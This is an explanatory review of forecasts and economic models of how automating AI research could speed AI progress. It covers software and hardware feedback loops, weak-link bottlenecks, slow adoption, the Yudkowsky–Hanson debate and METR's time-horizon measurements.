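METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, models the automation of AI research in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model has eight adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. In the median simulation, AI does more than 99% of AI research in late 2032. By 2035, most simulations have AI 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient as it was at the start, and research output 300 to 3,000 times as high. These gains don't require AI to automate coding completely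 or to have better research judgement than any person. But the model assumes that compute keeps growing at its current rate, so it supports the claim that feedback starts early but doesn't show that better software alone would be enough.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its April forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years, mostly because more careful modelling of AI's contribution to research reduced the speed-up it expected before that milestone. About three months later, however, project member Daniel Kokotajlo moved his own median forecast for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

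### Better judgement instead of more researchers

In the AI Futures Project's model, an explosion would also come from a different source. AI first takes over coding. Extra coders then help less and less, because the company doesn't have enough compute to run all the experiments they could write. After that, progress depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing a direction, picking the most informative experiments and learning the right lessons from them. A researcher with better taste makes more progress with the same number of experiments, and taste can improve without new chips.

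The model allows for what the AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of AI's capabilities takes less time than the last only because AI's taste is improving. This happens if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. The condition resembles λ > β, with λ replaced by the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute.

The model gives a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity with the values that Eli Lifland, one of its builders, thinks most plausible. With those values, it also gives a 26% chance that superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work) would arrive within a year of fully automated coding, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because AI might also speed up chip-making and the wider economy, so they aren't purely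 estimates of what software can do.

This version of the argument doesn't assume that a million mediocre researchers can replace a few very good ones. But it requires an estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which is harder to measure than efficiency. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's inputs come from data and the others are intuitive guesses.

### How long it takes to go round the loop

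Whenever *r* is above one, efficiency in the growth equation becomes infinite at a finite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, and shows that even the mathematical result is fragile.

One reason is that the result depends on the form of the equation. If the number of AI researchers is *A* and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, progress might follow

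d*A*/d*t* = *A* · log *A*

Growth is then faster than any exponential, but *A* is still finite at every date.

Ord's more important reason is that each turn of the loop takes time. In the growth equation, every tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, AI has to find an improvement and the company has to build it into a new model before that model can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If it never falls below some minimum, the loop can turn only a limited number of times before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, however large, so the total by that date is also finite.

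To produce an asymptote, generation times have to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If the first generation takes half a year, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, they all fit into one year. But if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit. When generation times shrink fast enough, the gain from each generation doesn't have to grow.

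Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings happen within four years. The example assumes that later doublings are no harder than earlier ones and that factories can make each new chip in half the time the last one took.

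Forethought had already considered whether training runs could shrink this way. Suppose a run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of ten of that gain to train a better model and the remaining factor of three to shorten the run to about 20 days. Another 30-fold gain, divided the same way, would shorten the next run to about a week. Developers could also improve a model without retraining it, by giving it better instructions and tools. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

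Ord thinks generation times will reach a floor. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes the model a good researcher, and the gains soon run out. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while generation times were falling, settle into a fast but steady exponential once they stopped falling, and level off as AI approached a ceiling.

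Progress could still be very fast even if each turn of the loop takes some minimum time. If every turn doubled efficiency and took at least a month, efficiency could rise up to 4,096-fold a year. Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year and could be dangerous.

The physical limit on how good software can get also matters, because *r* has to fall to zero as software approaches it. Forethought sees no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. Humans are probably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. Training the first fully automated AI researchers will also probably take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that better methods could save a lot. Both arguments make room for improvement likely, but they don't show how quickly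 *r* would fall as software improves.

Ord also warns against reading too much into measurements of *r*. Whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on the whole curve, and measurements cover only past growth. A value above one is some evidence that progress would accelerate, but it can't show that the acceleration would last.

### More labour or more intelligence

In the growth equation, *A* measures efficiency. When it doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers, but each one is only as able as before. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion. He regards the equation as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

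Chan and colleagues try to account for greater ability by letting *A* stand for training efficiency, which lets a company train a more capable model with the same chips. To keep the equation unchanged, they assume this is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could be too pessimistic, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius.

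It could also be too optimistic, because existing estimates of *r* measure efficiency gains in training, while the number of AI researchers depends on the cost of running them. Suppose a new method lets a model half the size perform equally well. Each copy then costs half as much to run, but training costs only a quarter as much, because the smaller model also needs about half as much data. If all progress worked this way, an *r* of 1.4 measured on training would be only 0.7 for running costs, and growth would slow down instead of accelerating. Forethought expects training and running efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates, because some methods reduce only the cost of running a model.

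Neither kind of efficiency is the same as generality. Ord points out that even with unlimited compute, current methods might not work well in fields where nobody can reliably score the output. An explosion in software efficiency could therefore leave AI short of AGI until researchers found a way to train it in those fields.

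## The case that the gain comes through the whole economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will speed up growth and technology mainly by doing ordinary paid work. The larger economy could then reinvest its output, while AI itself kept improving mostly because companies built more computing infrastructure. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to transform the wider economy before the laboratory, the reverse of what supporters of the research-only argument expect.

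### Why research might be a small part of the gain

Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Erdil and Barnett estimate that private and public research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating other work could make far more money.

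One objection is that these figures understate the value of research, because much of its benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if research were responsible for all technological progress, a 1% increase in research spending would raise output by only about 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for a 1% increase in labour.

But research could be a large part of AI progress even if it is a small part of US growth. Better software accounts for about 45% of the yearly growth in effective compute, based on 80,000 Hours' estimates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. An AI company can also use a better training method in its next model, so it probably keeps more of the benefit than most inventors do.

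Another reason Erdil and Barnett doubt that automated AI research would get far alone is that researchers need compute for experiments. Of the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. If labour and compute replace each other only as easily as labour and capital do in US manufacturing (an elasticity of about 0.7), a software explosion would stop before efficiency had risen tenfold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. If they are right, further progress would require more chips, and AI could speed up chip-making only by working throughout the industry and its suppliers.

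They also think research jobs are harder to automate than they look. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do could be done with abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The others called for laboratory skills, special equipment or long and complicated coordination. In their view, by the time AI could do all of that, it could also do most other jobs.

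This example is less convincing for AI research, which doesn't involve handling tissue samples. AI researchers do have to coordinate with colleagues and keep long projects on track, so part of the argument still applies. But AI could learn to do their work long before it could run a medical laboratory.

### How GATE turns spending into progress

*GATE* (2025), an economic model by Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues at Epoch AI, expresses the economic loop in equations. In the model, a single planner divides the world's output each year to give people the best stream of consumption over time.

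The planner can buy chips, fund research into better chips or fund research into better software. Better software improves every existing chip, while better chip designs improve only new ones. Doubling the rate of expansion more than quadruples its cost, and chips lose about 30% of their value each year to wear and obsolescence. Research has steeply diminishing returns. With the default settings, doubling spending on hardware research makes hardware improve only about 10% faster.

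Effective compute then determines the share of tasks that AI can do. Let *C*₀ be the amount at which AI starts taking over new tasks, *T* the amount at which it can do them all, and *f*₀ the share it can already do at the start. Between those two amounts, the share is

*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) · log(*C*/*C*₀) / log(*T*/*C*₀)

If *T* is 10,000 times *C*₀, as in Davidson's best guess for a similar gap, each tenfold increase in *C* automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start. *C* mostly reflects the largest training run, but the model also lets AI think for longer. In one example, using 100 times as much compute to run an AI makes up for a training run a tenth of the size.

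The planner uses the compute left over from training to run "digital workers" on the automated tasks, and people do the others. Because the economy needs every kind of task, the tasks AI can't do limit output. The planner divides that output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and the loop starts again.

| Main input | Default value |
|---|---|
| World output at the start | $110 trillion a year |
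| Human workforce | 3.6 billion |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | About 0.6 |
| Discount on future consumption | 5% a year |
| Best possible hardware efficiency | 100,000 times the starting level |

The model's builders assume that AI can do any task once it has enough effective compute. They consider the amount needed for full automation highly uncertain, and users can change both that amount and the size of the gap.

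In GATE, research depends on how much the planner spends on it. AI therefore helps research only by growing the economy that pays for it, not by doing researchers' work.

### What GATE finds

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) find that economic growth in their default simulation can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth of more than 30% a year, which they call "explosive", requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks.

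A rough calculation shows why growth rises so early. With GATE's default values and no extra buildings or machines, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks would raise output by about 80% if everyone who used to do those tasks moved to the others. Spread over three years, that is growth of more than 20% a year. If none of those people found other work, output would rise by only about 40%.

Potlogea and Ho also ran a more cautious version in which displaced workers never change jobs, developers undervalue research because others share the benefits, and investors see a 50% chance that AI will never get past 30% of tasks. Growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks and becomes explosive around full automation.

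The model does much worse on investment. The optimal AI investment it calculated for 2025 was about $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Even with cautious investors and undervalued research, the figure was about 15%, far more than actual spending. Potlogea and Ho couldn't identify the main reason for the difference, though they took it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also called the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. In this model, useful AI speeds up later progress through investment, so the dates it forecasts don't deserve much trust.

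The default simulation also provides little evidence on whether *useful* AI speeds up investment, because its planner knows from the start that AI will eventually do every task and so invests heavily before AI has earned much. The version with uncertain investors is closer to the economic threshold. When AI gets past 30% of tasks, investors learn that progress did not stop there, so they have one less reason to hold back.

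Growth in the whole economy would speed up AI less than an increase in AI's share of it. If world output doubled and AI kept the same share, AI companies could buy roughly twice as many chips at the same price. Training compute has recently grown fourfold a year, so that doubling would equal only about six months of growth. Economic growth would matter more once AI's share of spending could no longer rise.

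Epoch AI's *GATE: Modeling the trajectory of AI and automation* (2025) warns against treating its model's results as precise predictions. The model leaves out competition between AI companies and possible shortages of data, and it assumes that AI can replace people in physical work without robots. It also can't forecast wages or interest rates, or test the research-only argument. Potlogea and Ho say a software intelligence explosion could happen in GATE only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

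### How weak loops can combine

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both AI's direct work on research and its effect on the economy. In the model, progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

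Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can sustain it together. Suppose AI does all the research on software, and each doubling of AI labour eventually yields 0.7 doublings of software efficiency. More efficient software supplies more AI labour, so the first doubling leads to another 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34, and the gains die away. Now suppose AI also does all the research on chips, and each doubling of labour yields 0.5 doublings of chip efficiency. By themselves, these gains would die away even faster. But better chips and better software both let a company run more AI researchers, so the two gains add up. The first doubling now leads to 1.2 more, then 1.44, then 1.73, and progress accelerates.

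In this simplified version, the outcome depends on whether the sectors' values of *r* add up to more than one. If AI does only part of a sector's research and can replace human labour fairly easily, the sector contributes *r* times the share that AI does. Fully automated software research with an *r* of 0.95 would fall just short of one. Hardware research has an *r* of about 1.8 in GATE's default settings, so automating even 5% of it would add 0.09 and bring the total to 1.04.

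Davidson, Halperin and colleagues get a similar result in a simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, automating all of software research and 5% of other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Ord's doubts about infinite growth apply here too. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also find that tasks AI can't yet do don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

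This only partly supports the economy-wide view. The rest of the economy may determine whether progress accelerates, but the simulation still depends on fully automated software research, which Erdil and Barnett expect to come late.

Hardware may be a more reliable source of acceleration than software, though a slower one. In their 2025 essay, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. They think acceleration is even more likely with all three. But these are judgements, and the combined strength of the loops is hard to measure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues leave to future work the task of estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when economic feedback is included.

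### Whether wide deployment comes first

The two views differ on the order of events. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a response to Erdil and Barnett, describes the more familiar story as an "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion". If software alone could improve AI as fast as Forethought describes, far more advanced AI might arrive before most businesses had changed much.

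Erdil and Barnett expect AI to displace workers in many industries before it sharply accelerates either technology or economic growth. Jobs would disappear gradually, over several years or even decades, and public opinion about AI would change a great deal during that time. They think that even once AI can do all research, it would speed up science mainly through other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need.

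AI still can't do most jobs, so a sharp rise in the rate of AI progress now would count against this order. Cotra's judgement that AI has already doubled Anthropic's pace, or can be expected to, would be some evidence of such a rise. It wouldn't settle the matter, because Erdil and Barnett were writing about the full automation of research and much larger accelerations.

Another reason to expect research gains first is that AI companies can adopt their own tools faster than anyone else, without waiting for a release or for customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that AI companies already report faster research from using AI. Tadepalli's model holds the stock of chips fixed because more chips are unlikely to arrive soon enough for a fast feedback loop. A new chip factory takes roughly two years from the start of construction to production.

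Erdil and Barnett argue that AI companies will make more money by automating ordinary office work than by building specialised scientific reasoners. That may be true, but a company doesn't have to choose. It can sell a coding agent to customers and use the same agent to write the code for its own experiments.

Early adoption will probably speed up research before most other work, but it doesn't determine how far the speed-up can go. If automated researchers soon run short of compute for experiments, their companies will get an early burst of progress and then have to wait for more chips. The pace would then depend on investors, factories and power supplies, much as Erdil and Barnett expect.

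## The cases that partial automation changes little

The arguments so far assume that AI can speed up the whole of the work by doing part of it. Several economists think the gain will be small as long as people still have to do essential tasks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly because institutions take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI might have little effect until somebody found a missing insight, and then improve suddenly.

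### Weak links

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI learns to do 80 of them instantly. The project still takes 20 hours, so researchers can finish at most five times as many projects. This limit assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another.

Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They found that growth could explode if AI fully automated both research and the production of goods, but that bottlenecks might prevent this.

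In practice, one kind of work can often make up for some of another. A team with plenty of AI coders might test 50 versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Tadepalli gives a formula that allows for this. Let α be the share of research tasks AI can do, *L* the amount of human labour, *X* the amount of AI labour (measured in human researchers) and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below one. Once AI at least keeps up on its own tasks, research output is

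*R* = [α^(1/σ) · *X*^(−(1−σ)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · *L*^(−(1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

As AI labour grows without limit, the term containing *X* shrinks to zero, because its exponent is negative. Output then approaches *L* multiplied by

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Without AI, output would be *L*, so this expression is the most that AI can multiply research output by. When σ is zero, it reduces to 1/(1 − α), which gives the fivefold limit for 80% automation. When σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit for 80% automation is about 62-fold. That is the product of a factor of five from moving all the researchers to the remaining fifth of the tasks and a factor of about 12 from unlimited AI work on the other tasks.

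| Share of research tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 10 | 25 | 62 |
| 95% | 20 | 72 | 400 | 2,200 |

A company would need an enormous amount of AI labour to get close to these ceilings. With 80% automation and a σ of 0.61, output rises fivefold when AI labour is four times human labour, about 32-fold when it is a hundred times, and about 52-fold when it is a thousand times.

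Automating 80% of the research might be enough to double the pace of AI progress, even if tasks can't replace one another at all. It would multiply the output of research labour by five, and Cotra estimated that doubling the pace would require a multiple of between four and nine. Automating 20% would not be enough at any value of σ in the table.

### How weak the links are

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) uses a value equivalent to a σ of 0.5 for a typical research field. The value comes from an earlier study of teamwork in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which compared teams of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when machines take over some of the tasks.

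History gives some support for a low value. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take a lifetime by hand, while a computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up nearly as much. Jones points out that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) uses a lower σ of 0.3 for the whole economy, partly because computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it. This is good evidence that σ is below one across the economy, but it doesn't show what σ is in AI research.

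Tadepalli considers any value from 0 to 0.83 plausible, and over that range the ceiling for 80% automation rises from five to about 13,000.

Benjamin Jones considers a laboratory with a fixed budget, a third of which goes on machines and other non-labour costs. If AI made all the tasks that machines already do infinitely productive, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those tasks, and the rest needed equipment like microscopes and particle accelerators, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

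The gains are much larger if AI also takes over people's tasks. AI with unlimited ability would make research four times as fast if it took over a quarter of them, and 225 times as fast if it took over 90%. Even with unlimited ability, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks to speed research up tenfold. Jones concludes that taking over more tasks matters more than getting extraordinarily good at a few.

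He makes an exception for fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, in which a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously. AI research is partly such a field, though the compute available for experiments may limit its progress.

Jones and Tonetti extend the argument to growth over time. They find that most past productivity growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. If businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, the US private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. In their model, automation also leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up, but only slowly at first. If AI continues the historical pattern, average income in 2060 is just 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

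They also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. So weak links delay an explosion in this model but don't necessarily prevent one.

The historical part of the work depends on an unreliable measurement. Jones and Tonetti estimated how much of each industry was automated in each decade by asking ChatGPT's research tool to judge a list of tasks. If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

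Critics mostly accept the logic of weak links but expect AI to remove them sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version of the model in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest case. The blogger expects automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30% by then.

Tadepalli makes a similar point about AI research, where the ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks. He starts from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2023. The spread of task lengths in METR's tests suggests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If AI could do 80% of research tasks, one doubling would raise that share to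 about 92%, and the ceiling would rise from 62-fold to more than 600-fold.

Tadepalli asks whether software progress could sustain itself. He counts only the part of the growth in time horizons that comes from better software. On that basis, each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling about 11-fold, more than the twofold rise needed. His simulations meet this requirement 85% of the time. AI must also become efficient enough to supply the extra labour, which he considers the more likely obstacle.

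But Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and that METR's 96 timed tasks are a fair sample of research work. A ten-minute decision about which result to trust may be harder for AI than a day of coding. If AI remains unable to do a few short tasks like that, the ceiling could stop rising while time horizons keep growing.

A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that, as of September 2026, the feedback loops were not strong enough to sustain acceleration by themselves but were getting stronger. This is compatible with weak links that still limit progress but are starting to limit it less.

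### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly".

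They divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with those products, and finally organisations and laws change to make full use of them. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan said the last stage takes decades and had barely begun even in software engineering.

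His example is the electric factory. Owners first replaced their central steam engine with an electric one, which didn't bring the gains they expected. The benefit came from putting power wherever it was needed and reorganising the building around the assembly line. That took about 40 years, partly because it also required new ways of training and hiring workers.

Narayanan also cites unreliability as one reason businesses can't just hand over jobs to current AI. An AI agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. A business can safely automate work with the first kind of agent but not the second. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

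Another reason is that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If coding took no time and everything else stayed the same, engineers would get only 1.5 times as much done. This overlaps with the weak-links argument, although Narayanan thinks the other work may be growing as coding gets faster.

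Narayanan applies similar reasoning to AI laboratories in his comments on an Anthropic chart showing how much of its research and development AI has automated. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, leaving them the work between those tasks, which is hard to define but essential. Even if AI did 100% of the defined tasks in most cognitive jobs, he would not expect a sudden change. He also warns that researchers who use similar models may arrive at similar ideas, so each could produce more without the field advancing any faster.

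Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* forecast, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He sees AI's ability to improve itself as one of the main points in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor say it matters less to them because many obstacles lie outside the AI system, where better technical design can't remove them. For instance, a new drug still needs clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

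That is a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine but a weaker reason to expect it in AI, because AI companies can use new models in their own research straight away. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, predicted in February 2026 that automation would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, within a year or two.

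Slow adoption could hold back revenue from customers, since businesses may take years to work out what AI is worth to them. It could also hold back AGI by limiting what AI can learn. Narayanan points out that much of what doctors and lawyers know is unwritten, and that models will get access to it only gradually.

### A missing insight

Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) and described a "seed AI" that could start the process. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks what an AI would gain by using its improved thinking to improve itself again.

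A simple model shows how AI could have little effect for years and then a very large one. Suppose each improvement lets AI find *k* more of the same size. When *k* is below one, a single improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, counting itself. If *k* is 0.2, the total is only 1.25, so AI hardly helps. The total rises to two when *k* is 0.5 and ten when *k* is 0.9, and it has no limit when *k* is above one.

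If *k* rises gradually, progress speeds up visibly before *k* reaches one. But if a single discovery raises *k* from 0.2 to 1.2, there is almost no warning. Yudkowsky thought such discoveries were possible because one abstract idea can solve a huge number of problems, as Newton's calculus did.

The main evidence in the 2013 paper is human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew several-fold over a few million years, and each further gain in ability doesn't seem to have required more natural selection than the last. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that returns to better thinking don't diminish steeply. But it is a single case, and the obstacles to evolving intelligence may have little to do with those in AI research.

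The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky's view in a 2008 debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson thought most progress came from many small innovations, and that a capable AI would need a huge stock of specific knowledge as well as a good design. He thought no single project was likely to discover all of that alone. He expected competitors to copy and trade the useful parts, so better AI would speed up the whole economy instead of letting one system get far ahead.

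Hanson expected growth to speed up. The shifts from hunting to farming and from farming to industry had each made the economy grow many times faster, and he thought another such shift might make it double in months or even weeks. He expected software copies of human brains to cause this shift, and the gains to spread widely.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the argument in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games. Within three days it played better than the version that had beaten one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that a simple, general method could overtake centuries of accumulated knowledge. Hanson answered that computer science already had many general tools that did extremely well at particular tasks, none of which had let one project take over the economy.

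Large language models give some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One general method works for translation, coding and mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on design. But the models learned from a vast amount of human writing, and several competing companies built similar ones, which is closer to what Hanson expected. AI has also become useful without any final insight, though a sudden last step is still possible.

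People can find a better way of seeing a problem while they work on it, sleep on it and come back much more efficient. In his keynote, Narayanan offered the hypothesis, which still needed testing, that the AI systems of mid-2026 couldn't do this. He sees this limitation as one of many barriers that leave a long way to go. On Yudkowsky's view, a single discovery might remove several of them at once.

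Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such a jump, and neither do Jones and Tonetti, who assume that automation spreads gradually from task to task. But one is possible under the weak-link formula. Suppose AI does 80% of research tasks, a company has 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, and σ is 0.61. Research output would then be about 32 times the unaided level. If an insight suddenly let AI do 95% of the tasks, output would nearly triple, to about 91 times the unaided level.

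## How much further AGI lies beyond useful AI

How much time useful AI can save depends partly on how much work remains to reach AGI when useful AI arrives. Davidson guesses that the gap between the two is 10,000-fold in effective compute, but compute is only one way to measure it.

### Four measures that can disagree

People also state the gap in years, as the share of tasks AI can't yet do, or as the number of discoveries still missing. These measures are hard to convert into one another. Two forecasters who both accept the 10,000-fold gap can disagree by more than four years about when AGI will arrive, depending on how fast they think effective compute grows.

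The share of cognitive tasks that AI can do can also mislead people about how close AGI is. Suppose AI could do 95% of them, but the other 5% included learning an unfamiliar job over several months, which no existing training method could teach. No amount of extra compute would close the gap, and the time left would depend on when somebody found a method that worked, which might be next month or in 20 years. After the discovery, the compute that companies already had might be enough.

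Nobody can know in advance how many new insights AGI requires, and it may require none. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI mostly improved gradually and broadly, with little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. This is some evidence against the idea that progress depends on big discoveries. However, the study covered only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so tasks that need a missing insight may not have been in the sample.

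### Time horizons

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a person before a model's predicted chance of completing it falls to 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than a person would.

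A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After revising its set of tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for 2019–2025 and about 131 days since 2023.

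AI time horizons have grown faster than even people who study them expected. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called that forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR's next set of results, published in November by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, covered much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

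The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in its January set and used estimates for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses different tasks, put the same model at about 38 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. But if the human times were off by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

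The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models crossed most of the two-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the faster growth in time horizons since 2023, though growth hasn't slowed since they passed it.

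### What well-specified software tasks leave out

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with a clear goal that a program can check. METR compares them to work that a new employee or a freelancer could do without knowing the project. Someone who has worked on a codebase for years may do the same task much faster. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result.

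The horizon also depends on the field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an AI that can handle software tasks that take a person a working week could be limited to tasks of a few minutes in some other job.

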